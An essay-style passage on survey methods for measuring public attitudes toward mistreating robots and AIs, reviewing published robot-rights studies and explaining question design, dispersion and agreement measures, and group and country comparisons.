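The experiment shows which machines people care about more, but not what share of the public objects to harming any of them, because participants had to choose one being from every pair. Someone who thinks that no machine can be wronged still had to make 13 choices. Even if every participant had thought so, the experiment could have found that human-like bodies matter. Its results are therefore compatible with the tolerance for deletion in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, since people can think it worse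 to harm an AI that expresses emotion than one that doesn't, without thinking it wrong to delete the first.

The word "harm" didn't specify an act, so participants may have imagined kicking one being and deleting another. Ladak and colleagues asked 20 new people what they had understood by it. They tended to include both physical and psychological damage, and mostly explained their choices by referring to the beings rather than to particular acts. The sample is tiny, but it gives some reassurance that the effects concern the machines rather than the acts participants imagined. The descriptions also covered only behaviour, such as expressing emotions, and never stated that a being had feelings. Ladak and colleagues chose this because some people think that machines can't have feelings, but it left each participant to decide whether the beings were sentient.

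### Earlier surveys of robot rights

Before these studies, researchers mostly asked which rights robots should have. The topic had become prominent in 2017, when a draft report for the European Parliament proposed that advanced robots could become "electronic persons". For *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,270 US users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks. Respondents rated 11 rights from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and, on average, rejected ten of them. They most strongly rejected the right to own assets (−0.98) and the right to life (−0.96), while free speech and copyright scored about −0.39.

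The exception was protection from cruel treatment and punishment, which had very weak support at +0.17, much closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "somewhat agree".

Lima and colleagues also tested their wording by randomly varying the form of each statement. People read either a rule about how humans should behave, a statement of what robots should have or do, or a statement that robots should have "the right" to it. On cruelty, the word "right" lowered support by at least 0.39 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. They conclude that people oppose cruelty to robots but see a right as an unreasonable way to prevent it.

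On the right to life, a different form of statement got the least support, the one saying that nobody should be able to "turn off or kill" robots. Rules about human behaviour like this one got more support than the other forms on most rights, so the wording may explain the result. Few people would want to forbid switching off a robot, even if they disliked the thought of killing one. Because the statement combined the two verbs, we can't tell which one people rejected.

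Many of these opinions seem to have been weakly held. Participants spent an average of 98 seconds reading cards with facts about legal personhood, such as that a river in New Zealand is a legal person, and then rated the rights again. Support for all ten rejected rights rose, and about 17% of the people who had opposed robot rights overall now favoured them. Part of this shift may be politeness, because all the cards leaned toward granting rights and people who answer the same questions twice can guess what is expected of them. The answers about cruelty hardly moved. Their score of 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2 left plenty of room to rise, although Lima and colleagues think there was little. The cards may have had no bearing on cruelty.

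De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2021), in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, asked 200 Americans about 20 possible robot rights and found two groups of rights within which people's answers rose and fell together. One group, which they called sociopolitical rights, included voting, owning property and earning fair wages. The other consisted mostly of technical needs, such as energy, updates and maintenance, and respondents were much more willing to grant these. In an extended version with 439 people from the United States, Europe and Asia, de Graaf and colleagues (2022) found average support of 5.02 out of 7 for the technical group and 3.47 for the sociopolitical one.

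The two rights that concern mistreatment fell into different groups. The right not to be abused was grouped with the rights to energy and updates, while the right not to be "terminated indefinitely" was grouped with the rights to vote and own property. This split resembles the later finding that people object to insulting an AI but accept deleting one. It also means that researchers can't use answers about abuse to predict answers about deletion, or average the two into one score for "concern about mistreatment".

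Protection from abuse is an odd item to group with technical needs, since it is hardly one itself. De Graaf and colleagues suggest that people may have read it as a ban on damaging somebody else's property. If so, part of its popularity reflects respect for owners rather than for robots. The survey didn't specify who owned the robot, so we can't tell from its data whether this is right.

In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) told 1,061 US adults to assume that AI could feel pleasure and pain. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents thought the law should protect its welfare at a level of 50 on average, compared with the 24 they thought it currently received. The desired level for animals was 73. Only 33% would count any sentient AI as a person in law, and 35% would let one bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. Both figures were lower than for any other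 group in the survey, including corporations.

People were more willing to protect a machine than to give it legal standing, as Lima and colleagues also found when they surveyed people about cruelty. A study that measures only support for rights will therefore understate how many people object to mistreatment.

These percentages look close to the 37.7% who supported legal rights for sentient AIs in the 2023 AIMS wave, but Martínez and Winter included answers such as "it depends" and "insufficient knowledge" in the total, while the AIMS percentage excludes people with no opinion. If 17% of the AIMS sample had no opinion, the average for treatment questions in 2021, then about 31% of everyone asked would have supported legal rights.

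### A procedure for writing the questions

None of these studies varied the act, the robot and its supposed sentience separately. A researcher can do so by giving respondents different versions of a short story. In the story, a man owns a humanoid robot, a robot dog or a chatbot. In some versions scientists have shown that it can feel pain, in others they have shown that it feels nothing, and the rest leave this out. The man then kicks it, destroys it, insults it or permanently deletes its software. A computer chooses each detail at random and skips combinations that make no sense, such as kicking a chatbot. Each respondent judges whether the man's act was acceptable.

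That makes 30 possible stories, few enough for one survey. If 1,200 people each judge five, every story gets about 200 answers. The margin of error for a single story is then about seven points, which is too wide for fine comparisons. But comparing all the stories in which the machine feels pain with all those in which it feels nothing uses 2,000 answers a side, and the margin for that comparison is slightly more than three points.

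The robot's owner should be the same in every story, because otherwise some people will be condemning damage to another person's property. If condemnation drops sharply once the story says that the person mistreating the robot owns it, that is a sign of this mistake. Acts that mainly endanger other people, such as biasing an AI's results, belong in a different survey.

A researcher can check whether an apparent difference between robots comes from the act by comparing only people who judged the same act. If the difference shrinks or disappears, the act was producing some or all of it. This check isn't possible for the spider robot in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, because nobody saw another robot lose its legs.

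After the moral question, researchers should ask whether the machine can feel, even when the story gives the answer, because some people won't believe it. When the story doesn't say, and people who think the machine can feel condemn the act much more often than others do, part of the apparent moral disagreement is a factual one about whether it can feel. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that compared reactions to autonomous and non-autonomous versions of a fictional assistant, Corion, and also measured how sentient people thought it was. Without that measure, the researchers couldn't have told whether an effect of autonomy on moral concern came from people assuming that an autonomous machine has feelings.

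Every question should offer "no opinion" as a separate answer. Without it, undecided people tend to choose a midpoint such as "neither agree nor disagree", which mixes them with people who hold a moderate view.

Researchers should also report how many people chose "no opinion", because leaving them out can create a false trend. Suppose 500 people in a sample of 1,000 condemn an act, 400 accept it and 100 have no opinion. Among those with an opinion, 56% condemn the act. If 150 of those who accepted it later choose "no opinion", that share rises to 67%, even though the number who condemn the act is still 500.

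Verbs such as "torture" and "kill" need to be replaced with neutral ones or tested for their effect on answers. Yang and colleagues avoided such verbs by showing a video and asking whether it was "morally acceptable to treat the robot as it was in the video". They then asked about the same actions toward an animal, which gives a useful comparison. In a written survey, half the respondents can read that the man "killed" the chatbot and half that he "permanently deleted" it, with everything else the same. The verb then explains any difference larger than chance. Milder words need testing too. De Graaf and colleagues replaced "torture" with "abuse" and "killed" with "terminated", but "abuse" already implies that the act is wrong.

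A loaded verb can also hide differences in how people judge the treatment of different machines. If "torture" makes people imagine suffering, they may condemn torturing a robot vacuum cleaner almost as strongly as torturing a humanoid, and adding "sentient" will change fewer answers. In the 2023 surveys, adding "sentient" raised agreement with the torture statement by about 15 points and with the physical damage statement by about 19, but a difference that small could be chance.

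The direction of a statement also matters, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. In the 2023 supplement, agreeing with any of the six statements about how people treat AIs meant showing concern for them, so this tendency inflates apparent concern. A survey can correct for this by asking a random half of the sample whether they agree that the act is wrong and the other half whether they agree that it is acceptable. If 60% agree with the first statement and 55% with the second, at least 15% would have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

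## Measuring how far the public agrees

Well-written questions can still give a misleading picture if researchers publish only the average answer. Eriksson and colleagues report an average acceptability score of 4.75 out of 7 for deleting an AI companion. Nearly everyone may have answered 4, 5 or 6. But the average would be about the same if 56% had answered 3 and 44% had answered 7, and then most people would have found the deletion unacceptable. The paper lists only an average for each act, but the raw data are public, so anyone could check how the answers were distributed.

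An average near the end of the scale is clearer evidence of how far people agree. Feeding an AI false data to bias its results scored an average of 1.50. Because 1 is the lowest possible rating, at most one person in six can have answered 4 or higher, so at least five in six must have rated the act unacceptable. Deletion and other disputed acts tend to score nearer the middle, where an average is least informative about agreement.

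### Variance and kurtosis

Suppose that two publics use a seven-point scale, from completely unacceptable to completely acceptable, to judge an owner who kicks his own robot dog:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm public | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Divided public | 30% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 30% |

Both publics average exactly 4, so the mean does not show how they differ. *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson, 1996) also used variance and kurtosis to describe differences like this one.

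Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the lukewarm public, 10% of people are three points from the mean, 20% are two points away and 40% are one point away, so the variance is 0.10 × 9 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.40 × 1 = 2.1. In the divided public, the variance is 0.60 × 9 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.10 × 1 = 6.3. Variance on this scale ranges from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 9, when half the public answers 1 and half 7.

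Variance is also half the average squared difference between the answers of two people picked at random, so it is a natural measure of how spread out opinions are. For a yes-or-no question coded 0 and 1, it equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers coded 1. This is half the chance that two people picked at random disagree.

Kurtosis helps show whether people fall into separate camps. To calculate it, a researcher raises each distance from the mean to the fourth power, averages the results and divides by the variance squared. That gives 11.7 ÷ 2.1² = 2.65 for the lukewarm public and 51.9 ÷ 6.3² = 1.31 for the divided one. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and the lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when people split evenly between two answers. DiMaggio and colleagues subtract 3, which gives −0.35 and −1.69. Software packages also differ, so researchers should note which version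 they publish.

Variance and kurtosis can change independently. If half the public answers 3 and half answers 5, the variance is 1. If the halves answer 1 and 7 instead, the variance is 9. The kurtosis is 1 in both cases, as it is for any two equal camps with nobody between them, however far apart they are. DiMaggio and colleagues looked for such camps because they lack people in the middle, who can often broker between the extremes. In about twenty years of American surveys, they found little growth in division except over abortion and between the parties. Evans (2003) added several more years of data in *Have Americans' Attitudes Become More Polarized?* and again found little general polarization.

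Kurtosis works badly when the camps are unequal. If 80% of a public answers 7 and 20% answers 1, the kurtosis is 3.25, higher than a bell curve's, although nobody is in the middle. Neither variance nor kurtosis works well with three camps, as Downey and Huffman (2001) found in *Attitudinal Polarization and Trimodal Distributions*, using simulated answers and real ones from 1994. Suppose that 35% of people answer 1, 30% answer 4 and 35% answer 7. The variance is 6.3, the same as in the divided public, and the kurtosis is 1.43, barely different. Only a chart of the answers would make the neutral 30% obvious.

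### Van der Eijk's agreement coefficient

The political scientist Cees van der Eijk proposed a different measure in 2001, designed for ordered rating scales. His agreement coefficient, *A*, is 1 when everyone gives the same answer, 0 when answers spread evenly over the scale, and −1 when the public splits equally between the two ends.

To calculate it, a researcher divides the distribution into horizontal layers, scores each layer and averages the scores, weighting each by the share of people in that layer. In the lukewarm public, at least 5% of people chose each of the seven answers, so the bottom layer is 5% on every answer. It contains 35% of the public and scores 0. The second layer is 5% on each answer from 2 to 6, so it contains 25% and scores 1/3. The third is 10% on each answer from 3 to 5, so it contains 30% and scores 2/3. The top layer contains the remaining 10%, who all answered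 4, and scores 1. The weighted average is 0.38.

These scores come from the formula 1 − (*S* − 1)/(*K* − 1), where *S* is the number of answers that the layer occupies and *K* is the number on the scale. If there are gaps between the occupied answers, the researcher multiplies the score by a correction, *U*, which Ecker (2010), in *User-written Stata Program*, sets out:

*U* = [(*K* − 2)*T* − (*K* − 1)*D*] / [(*K* − 2)(*T* + *D*)]

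*T* and *D* are based on every set of three answers of which the layer occupies exactly two. *T* is the number of sets with the empty answer at one end, and *D* is the number with it in the middle. The top layer of the divided public holds 40% of people, all at 1 or 7. The five answers between them are empty, so *T* is 0, *D* is 5 and *U* is −1.2. Multiplying *U* by the basic score of 5/6 gives −1 for this layer. With the other layers included, *A* for the divided public is −0.43.

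The coefficient is more useful than variance for comparing surveys with different scales, such as the six-point AIMS questions and the seven-point ones that Eriksson and colleagues used, because its limits are always −1 and 1. The two measures can also rank publics differently when opinion is lopsided. The public that splits 80–20 between the ends of the scale is more divided by variance than a public spread evenly over all seven answers (5.76 against 4), but it also has slightly more agreement as measured by *A* (0.2 against 0). Both results make sense, since most people in the lopsided public share an answer but the rest are as far from them as possible. *A* is better for measuring how much people cluster, and variance for measuring how far apart they are.

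Ruedin (2023), in *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt*, points out that *A* needs at least three answer options, which rules out yes-or-no questions, and doesn't show which answer people agree on. He recommends reporting it with a measure of the typical answer, such as the median. Without such a measure, a reader couldn't tell whether the public condemns kicking robots or accepts it.

### Camps that hold across several questions

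All these measures describe one question at a time. DiMaggio and colleagues imagine a public in which everyone tosses a coin to choose between two extreme positions on each issue. Each question would look as polarised as possible, but the public would not divide into lasting camps, because two people who agreed on one issue would have only an even chance of agreeing on the next.

Researchers can look for lasting camps with latent class analysis, which assumes that the public consists of a few hidden groups. Each group has its own probability of giving each answer, and within a group the answers to different questions are independent. A computer searches for the group sizes and probabilities that best reproduce the combinations of answers in the data. Suppose that each person in one half of the public has a 90% chance of calling each of two acts wrong, and each person in the other half has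 a 10% chance. Overall, 50% condemn each act. If answers to the two questions were independent across the whole public, 25% would condemn both, but with these groups 41% do, and that surplus of matching answers is the evidence for the groups.

Mendelová's (2023) master's thesis at Charles University in Prague, *Humans, artificial intelligence and sentience*, applied this method to the 2021 AIMS data. Her computer couldn't handle more than six questions at once, so she divided the questions into six sets and looked for three groups of respondents in each. One set covered respect for sentient AIs, their place in the moral circle, and whether damaging, reprogramming or torturing them is wrong. About 59% of respondents fell into a group that generally agreed with these statements but gave mixed answers on reprogramming. Another 23% generally disagreed, and 17% mostly had no opinion. By the working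 rule, 59% is far too few for agreement, and 23% is close to the quarter that marks a contested question, although one survey can't show whether the group that disagreed will last.

Mendelová then ran a further analysis on people's group memberships to find camps that held across the sets. It produced three groups of similar size:

| Share of respondents | Description |
|---|---|
| 38% | Mixed views on protecting AIs, some very supportive and some opposed; often worried about the danger; the oldest group |
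| 33% | Generally supportive of AI welfare, but only in passive ways; the youngest group |
| About 29% | Generally supportive, but unsure whether some harmful acts are wrong; most exposed to AI at work and in the media |

These results are weak evidence that Americans fall into three camps. Mendelová calls the largest group "very contradictory", and its members disagree about protecting AIs, so they don't share a position on that question. She chose three groups throughout, partly so that she could interpret and link the results, and she reports fit statistics only for that number. The second stage also treats each person's group as certain, although the first stage gives only the probability that a person belongs to each group.

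The age profiles are also puzzling. She reports that about half of the 59% who objected to mistreatment were over 60, but her cross-tabulations show that older people were less supportive of protecting AIs.

One set of questions, mostly about banning certain kinds of AI, produced groups of respondents that made no sense to the researcher, and she dropped it from the final analysis. One group seemed to agree and disagree with everything, another had no opinion on anything, and the last chose extreme answers at both ends. These groups seem to differ in how people use a rating scale rather than in what they believe. A researcher using this method can't tell the two apart without looking closely at each group's answers.

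### One shared set of answers

Cultural consensus analysis is based on the opposite assumption, that everyone draws on a single set of answers, which some people know better than others. A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced it in 1986 for anthropology. A researcher might ask people whether each of 40 acts toward a robot is wrong, then calculate how often each pair of people gives the same answer.

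The model assigns each person a "competence", the chance that she knows the shared answer to a question. When she doesn't know it, she guesses. If two people have competences of 0.8 and 0.5, both know the answer to 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the questions. On the other 60%, at least one of them is guessing, so they match by luck half the time, which adds another 30%. Their answers should therefore match on 70% of the questions.

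If one set of answers fits everyone, these competences alone can reproduce the matches between all pairs of people. The researcher tests this with factor analysis, which finds the main patterns in the table of matches after correcting for luck. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest pattern should be at least three times as strong as the next, and hardly anyone should have a negative competence. The second condition is needed because two camps that gave opposite answers to every question would also produce only one pattern, but everyone in one camp would have a negative competence.

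Survey answers can pass the test too easily if most of the questions are about acts on which nearly everyone agrees. Two groups of equal size could agree on 30 of the 40 acts, give opposite answers on the other ten, and still just reach the three-to-one mark. If those ten included kicking and deletion, "one shared set of answers" would describe the public poorly. The word "competence" is also misleading for moral questions, since a low score shows only that someone's answers are unusual, not that they are wrong.

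The method requires people to have answered the same questions. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, even two people with the same list had rated only about three of the same items on average, too few to usefully measure how often their answers matched. The AIMS statements about how people treat AIs would suit the method better, but they all express concern for AIs, so people who agree with whatever they read would appear to share a culture.

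### The intraclass correlation

Eriksson and colleagues measured agreement across their 100 items with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings due to differences between items. It was 36.7%, which they regard as support for the view that people widely share these judgements.

The figure does show that people in general find some acts more acceptable than others. It is also roughly the correlation expected between the ratings of two randomly chosen people, and a correlation of 0.37 allows considerable disagreement. The other 63.3% of the variation arises because some people are more lenient about everything, some rank the acts differently, and some would give a different answer if asked again.

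Averages can be very reliable even when individuals disagree this much. With about 70 ratings per item, the averages should correlate at about 0.98 with those from another sample of the same kind, which helps explain how Eriksson and colleagues could predict them so accurately. This reliability is evidence that the public as a whole ranks the acts consistently, but not that most people share the ranking.

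The intraclass correlation also depends on which items are on the list. The average ratings of the 20 treatments of AI have a variance of about 1.5. If the intraclass correlation of 36.7% also applied to these 20 items, the variance among people rating the same act would be about 2.6. With a list of milder acts whose averages had half as much variance, the correlation would fall to about 22%, even if people disagreed about each act as much as before. Adding acts that almost nobody defends would raise it. The full list included letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, which scored 1.31.

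A variance of 2.6 is much closer to the lukewarm public's 2.1 than to the divided public's 6.3, which suggests that most of these acts do not split people into extreme camps. But 2.6 is a rough estimate averaged over many acts, so people could nearly all agree about biased data and still be sharply divided over deletion.

### People with no opinion

Suppose 1,000 people answer a question about smashing a robot: 420 say it is wrong, 280 say it is acceptable and 300 have no opinion. The 420 are 60% of those with a view but only 42% of the whole sample. Whenever more than one person in six has no opinion, 60% of those with a view is less than half of the sample.

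In the 2021 AIMS survey, an average of 17% of respondents answered "no opinion" to questions about the treatment of sentient AIs, compared with 4% for questions about animals and 5% for questions about the environment. The AIMS percentages leave these people out, so about 90% of those with a view would have to agree for agreement to reach three quarters of all respondents. According to Mendelová, 82% of those with a view agreed in 2021 that sentient AIs deserve protection from people who enjoy hurting them. If 17% had no opinion on this question too, about 68% of the whole sample agreed, which is below the three-quarters threshold for counting a question as agreed.

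Researchers disagree about how to count undecided respondents when calculating dispersion. Pauketat and colleagues assigned them the midpoint in their indexes, partly because dropping them could bias the results if they differ from everyone else. DiMaggio and colleagues left them out, arguing that ignorance "does not moderate views". If 17% of people have no opinion and the rest answer like the divided public, placing the undecided at the midpoint of 4 lowers the variance from 6.3 to 5.2, although nobody has become more moderate.

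When researchers measure disagreement, it is better to leave out respondents who have no opinion, provided they report how many there are. Someone who has never thought about robot abuse doesn't hold a moderate view of it. But when researchers report how many people condemn an act, they should give the figure as a percentage of everyone they asked.

### Answers made up on the spot

Converse later called the near-random answers he had found "non-attitudes". In his simplest model, part of the public has a fixed view and the rest pick one of two sides at random at each interview. People who answer at random switch sides half the time, so if 20% of respondents switch between two interviews, about 40% of all respondents were answering at random.

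Random answers from people without a firm view make agreement look weaker than it is. If 70% of the public has a firm view, 80% of that group condemns an act, and the other 30% answer at random, then 71% of survey responses will condemn it. That is below the three-quarters threshold, although agreement among people with firm views is above it.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly is the best way to check whether their answers reflect real opinions, and three interviews are better than two. When people really change their minds, more of them end up on the other side after four years than after two. People who answer at random switch equally often over any interval, which is roughly what Converse saw on some questions. The political scientist Christopher Achen offered another explanation in 1975, arguing that much of the switching came from vague questions, which people with stable views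 could understand differently each time. "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle" could easily be such a question.

The Sentience Institute could test this by asking 300 AIMS respondents the same questions again a month later. It could then estimate the share who switched sides to within about five percentage points. It would need to count undecided respondents separately, because moving from "no opinion" to "agree" is different from moving from "disagree" to "agree".

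### Signs that a measure has failed

Researchers can catch many of these failures by checking the data:

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A middling average conceals two camps | On a seven-point scale, a variance well above 4 or a negative agreement coefficient | Publish the share of people giving each answer |
| Two surveys differ only because their scales do | The gap in variance shrinks when both use the same number of options | Compare agreement coefficients, or use one scale |
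| Latent class analysis finds groups that don't exist | Two random halves of the sample produce different groups | Report only groups that appear in both halves |
| Easy items inflate agreement | The intraclass correlation drops when the researcher removes acts that nearly everyone judges alike | Analyse the disputed acts separately |
| People click through without reading | They give the same answer to statements that contradict each other | Report results with and without them |
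| Percentages leave out the undecided | The number of people behind each percentage varies widely between questions | Give percentages of everyone surveyed |
| People make up answers | As many switch sides after a month as after a year | Re-interview part of the sample |

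## Comparing groups and countries

Under the working rule, a question counts as agreed only if about three quarters of every major group take the same side, so researchers have to break the national figure down by group. Even a wide gap between groups may account for only a small part of the disagreement within a country.

Suppose a country is made up of two groups of equal size, and 80% of one group and 50% of the other condemn an owner who smashes his own robot. The national figure is 65%, so the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Most of it comes from disagreement within the groups. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in the first group and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the second, which averages 0.205. The other 0.0225 comes from the difference between the groups, since each is 15 points from the national figure and 0.15² = 0.0225. So although the groups are 30 points apart, only about 10% of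 the variance (0.0225 ÷ 0.2275) is between them.

Two people from the same group disagree 41% of the time on average, compared with 50% for two people from different groups. Closing the gap between the groups would not necessarily reduce overall disagreement. If both groups moved to 65%, the total variance would still be 0.2275.

The gap still matters for deciding whether the question is contested. The question is contested in this example, because half of one group accepts what most of the other group condemns.

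### Choosing groups and checking the wording

Researchers should choose which groups to compare before they look at the answers. Comparing people by ten traits on six measures of concern for AIs takes 60 comparisons, and about three would look statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold even if none of the traits made a difference. For the 2021 AIMS survey, Pauketat and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and used a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons.

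The question also has to mean the same thing in each group, a property called measurement invariance. Suppose that several questions all measure one attitude, concern for robots. A simple model of the answer to any one of them is:

answer = *τ* + *λ* × concern + error

Here *λ* is how much the answer rises as concern rises, and *τ* is the expected answer when concern is zero. If *λ* is the same in two groups for every question, researchers can compare how concern relates to other things, such as religion, in those groups. To compare the groups' average concern, they also need *τ* to be the same for every question.

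Translation can easily change *τ*. One AIMS statement is that sentient robots and AIs "deserve to be treated with respect", and Japanese has more than one word for respect. *Sonchō* means taking someone's rights or wishes seriously, while *sonkei* is closer to looking up to someone. If the translation used *sonkei*, many people who object to kicking a robot would disagree with the statement because they don't think robots deserve admiration. Japan would then look less concerned than the United States even if the two publics felt the same.

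A researcher can detect a translation problem by asking about several acts. If Japanese and American respondents give similar answers about hitting, insulting and deleting a robot, but the Japanese respondents score a point lower on respect, the translation is the likely cause.

The word "soul" is harder to fix, because the ideas behind it differ as well as the words. Ikari, Sato and colleagues compared adults in the United States and Japan in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*. One statement in the study was that hand-made objects acquire part of their maker's soul. An American who believes that God gives souls only to humans may reject this even if she treasures a quilt her grandmother made. Someone who grew up with Shinto, the traditional Japanese religion, may find it less strange.

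As a precaution, Ikari and colleagues left out a set of questions about divinity in nature because it was too closely tied to Shinto. They also showed everyone the same pictures of three humanoid robots, which Japanese and Western participants had rated similarly in an earlier study. Being religious still seemed to mean different things in Japan and the United States. The correlation between holding supernatural beliefs and visiting places of worship was 0.43 in the United States but only 0.15 in Japan, where people also visit shrines to sightsee or to pray for their families. The researchers therefore analysed belief and attendance separately.

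Invariance can also fail within one country. People who have read about animal ethics are more likely to know the phrase "moral circle", which AIMS does not define. If vegans agree more often that AIs belong in the moral circle, part of the gap could come from their familiarity with the phrase.

### How small a gap has to be

A gap needs a margin of error, like any other estimate. With 600 people in each group, the margin for the 30-point gap in the example is about five points. Weighting a sample to match the census makes margins wider. Pauketat and colleagues report that the 1,232 people in the 2021 AIMS survey gave about as much precision as an unweighted sample of 942. That makes every margin about 14% wider. Both groups should also come from the same kind of survey panel, since Pauketat and colleagues found that the choice of panel can shift measured attitudes to AI.

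Researchers often find "no significant difference" and conclude that two groups agree, but a small sample can produce that result even when the groups are far apart. An equivalence test avoids the mistake. The researcher first sets the largest gap that she would consider unimportant, say ten points. She then estimates the gap with a 90% confidence interval, and she says that the groups agree only if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

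Suppose that 60% of one group and 63% of another condemn an act. With 100 people in each group, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +14 percentage points. The difference isn't significant, but the groups could easily be more than ten points apart. With 400 people in each group, the interval runs from about −3 to +9, and the researcher can say that the groups are within ten points of each other.

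The ten-point threshold is a judgement, but a reasonable one for this subject. In 2023, concern was 11 to 19 points higher when a question included the word "sentient", so a gap of less than ten points between groups is smaller than the apparent effect of adding that word.

### Age, sex, religion, diet and exposure to AI

Pauketat and colleagues used regressions on data from the 2021 AIMS survey to predict people's scores on six measures of moral consideration, first from demographic traits alone and then with psychological traits added. A vegan diet and frequent exposure to stories and information about AI stood out as predictors. Age and gender were also consistent predictors, while religion, education, income, region, race and political orientation predicted scores on only some of the measures.

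Vegans tended to show more concern for AIs, which fits the finding that people who care about animals and the environment tend to care more about sentient AIs. But vegans are too few to explain much of the public's disagreement. In a 2023 Gallup poll, about 1% of Americans called themselves vegan, which would be a dozen people in a sample of this size. If 95% of vegans and 65% of everyone else condemned an act, that 30-point gap would account for less than 0.5% of the total variance in responses.

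Only some kinds of exposure to AI predicted concern. People who more often read or watched material about robots and AI, including science fiction, news and research papers, scored differently from others on five of the six measures. Owning a robotic or AI device predicted none of them. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that stories may shape opinion more than owning devices does, but people who already care about robots may also seek out stories about them.

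Regressions also compare people who differ in one trait but are alike in the others, which is slightly different from measuring the gap between groups. If religious Americans are older on average, a regression separates the effect of religion from that of age. The working rule uses the overall difference between religious and non-religious people, whatever produces it.

The clearest published difference by age is in beliefs about whether any current AI is sentient. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, 25.6% of people aged 18 to 35 thought that some was, compared with 10.7% of those aged 55 and over. If younger people turn out to object more to kicking a robot, this difference in belief could be part of the reason. A researcher could check by comparing younger and older people who give the same answer about sentience.

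Effects were more consistent in the one-off 2023 supplement. Pauketat and colleagues report that age, gender, political orientation, being religious and exposure to AI each predicted at least five of eight measures. But only two of the eight were about how people treat AIs. The rest covered topics such as risk, trust and whether language models have minds, so a trait could predict five measures without predicting either of the two about treatment.

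### Is robot mistreatment a partisan issue?

The treatment of AIs was probably not a partisan question in the United States in 2021 in the way that abortion is. Pew's 2024 figures put the parties 44 points apart on abortion. If the gap over the treatment of AIs had been anywhere near that size, political orientation would almost certainly have been among the consistent predictors in 2021, and it was not.

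That does not rule out a smaller gap, and the 2023 supplement is some evidence that political orientation had become more important, at least for attitudes to AI in general. But political orientation is not quite the same as party, since both parties include moderates.

Polls on other AI questions show little sign of a party split. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would cause human extinction. Republicans and Democrats differed little on that question or on data centers. Fear of AI is separate from views on whether people may abuse it, but the poll at least shows that the parties have not taken opposite sides on AI as a whole.

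Anyone can test the claim directly because the AIMS data are open to other researchers, as Pauketat and colleagues explain. A single wave has barely enough people for the test. If a quarter of the 1,344 people in the 2026 sample are liberals and a quarter are conservatives, the margin of error for the gap between them is about eight or nine points, assuming that weighting reduces precision as much as it did in 2021. The observed gap would have to be under three points to pass the ten-point equivalence test. Combining the five waves, which include 5,995 people, would cut the margin to about four points, but it would hide any growth in the gap since 2021.

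The claim that robot mistreatment is a partisan issue currently lacks support. The Sentience Institute's summary of the 2026 results gives only national figures, which cannot show whether attitudes differ by party.

### AI researchers and the American public

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues put the same questions to 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. They asked about systems with "subjective experience", which they defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. This definition is broader than sentience because it would include a machine that sees colours but never enjoys or suffers anything.

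Each group was largely divided on whether people should protect the welfare of such systems for the systems' own sake, and support did not differ significantly between the groups. That alone doesn't show that the groups agree. The number of answers varied by question, and the published statistics for one question suggest that only about 500 people answered it. With 250 people in each group, a real gap of several points could easily go undetected.

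The evidence of agreement is better on a related question. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The average was 61.9% for the public and 60.2% for the researchers. If everyone answered, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +4 points, which easily passes the ten-point equivalence test. But nearly all the variation is within the groups, with standard deviations of 30 points for the public and 27 for the researchers. Two researchers typically differ from each other by much more than the two group averages do.

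The gaps were wider on what to do about such systems:

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public who agree | AI researchers who agree |
|---|---|---|
| It should have "computing rights", such as energy and updates | 49% | 35% |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 17% |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 85% | 68% |
| Governments should regulate it immediately | 66% | 41% |
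| It is more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% | 46% |

The public was more cautious than researchers about building these machines and somewhat more generous about maintaining them. The evidence for the second difference is weaker, because the result on computing rights only just survived the correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the public also thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, but most researchers did not. Someone who holds the public's view might therefore conclude that a capable AI therapist has feelings.

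These comparisons are possible only because both groups answered the same questions. Dreksler and colleagues found a 24-point gap between the US public and AI researchers, 17% of whom said developers should never build AI with subjective experience. Comparing that 17% with the 2021 AIMS survey, in which 58% of Americans with an opinion supported a global ban on developing sentient AI, would suggest a gap of 41 points. Even the 24-point gap may not be entirely due to the researchers' work, because people who publish at AI conferences probably also differ from the US public in age, sex and nationality.

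### The United States and Japan

Journalists and scholars have long described Japan as unusually fond of robots. Ikari and colleagues tested whether Japanese people also object more than Americans to harming robots. In an online survey, 1,802 American and 1,979 Japanese adults rated 13 acts from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). Some acts were physical, such as repeatedly firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods, and others were social.

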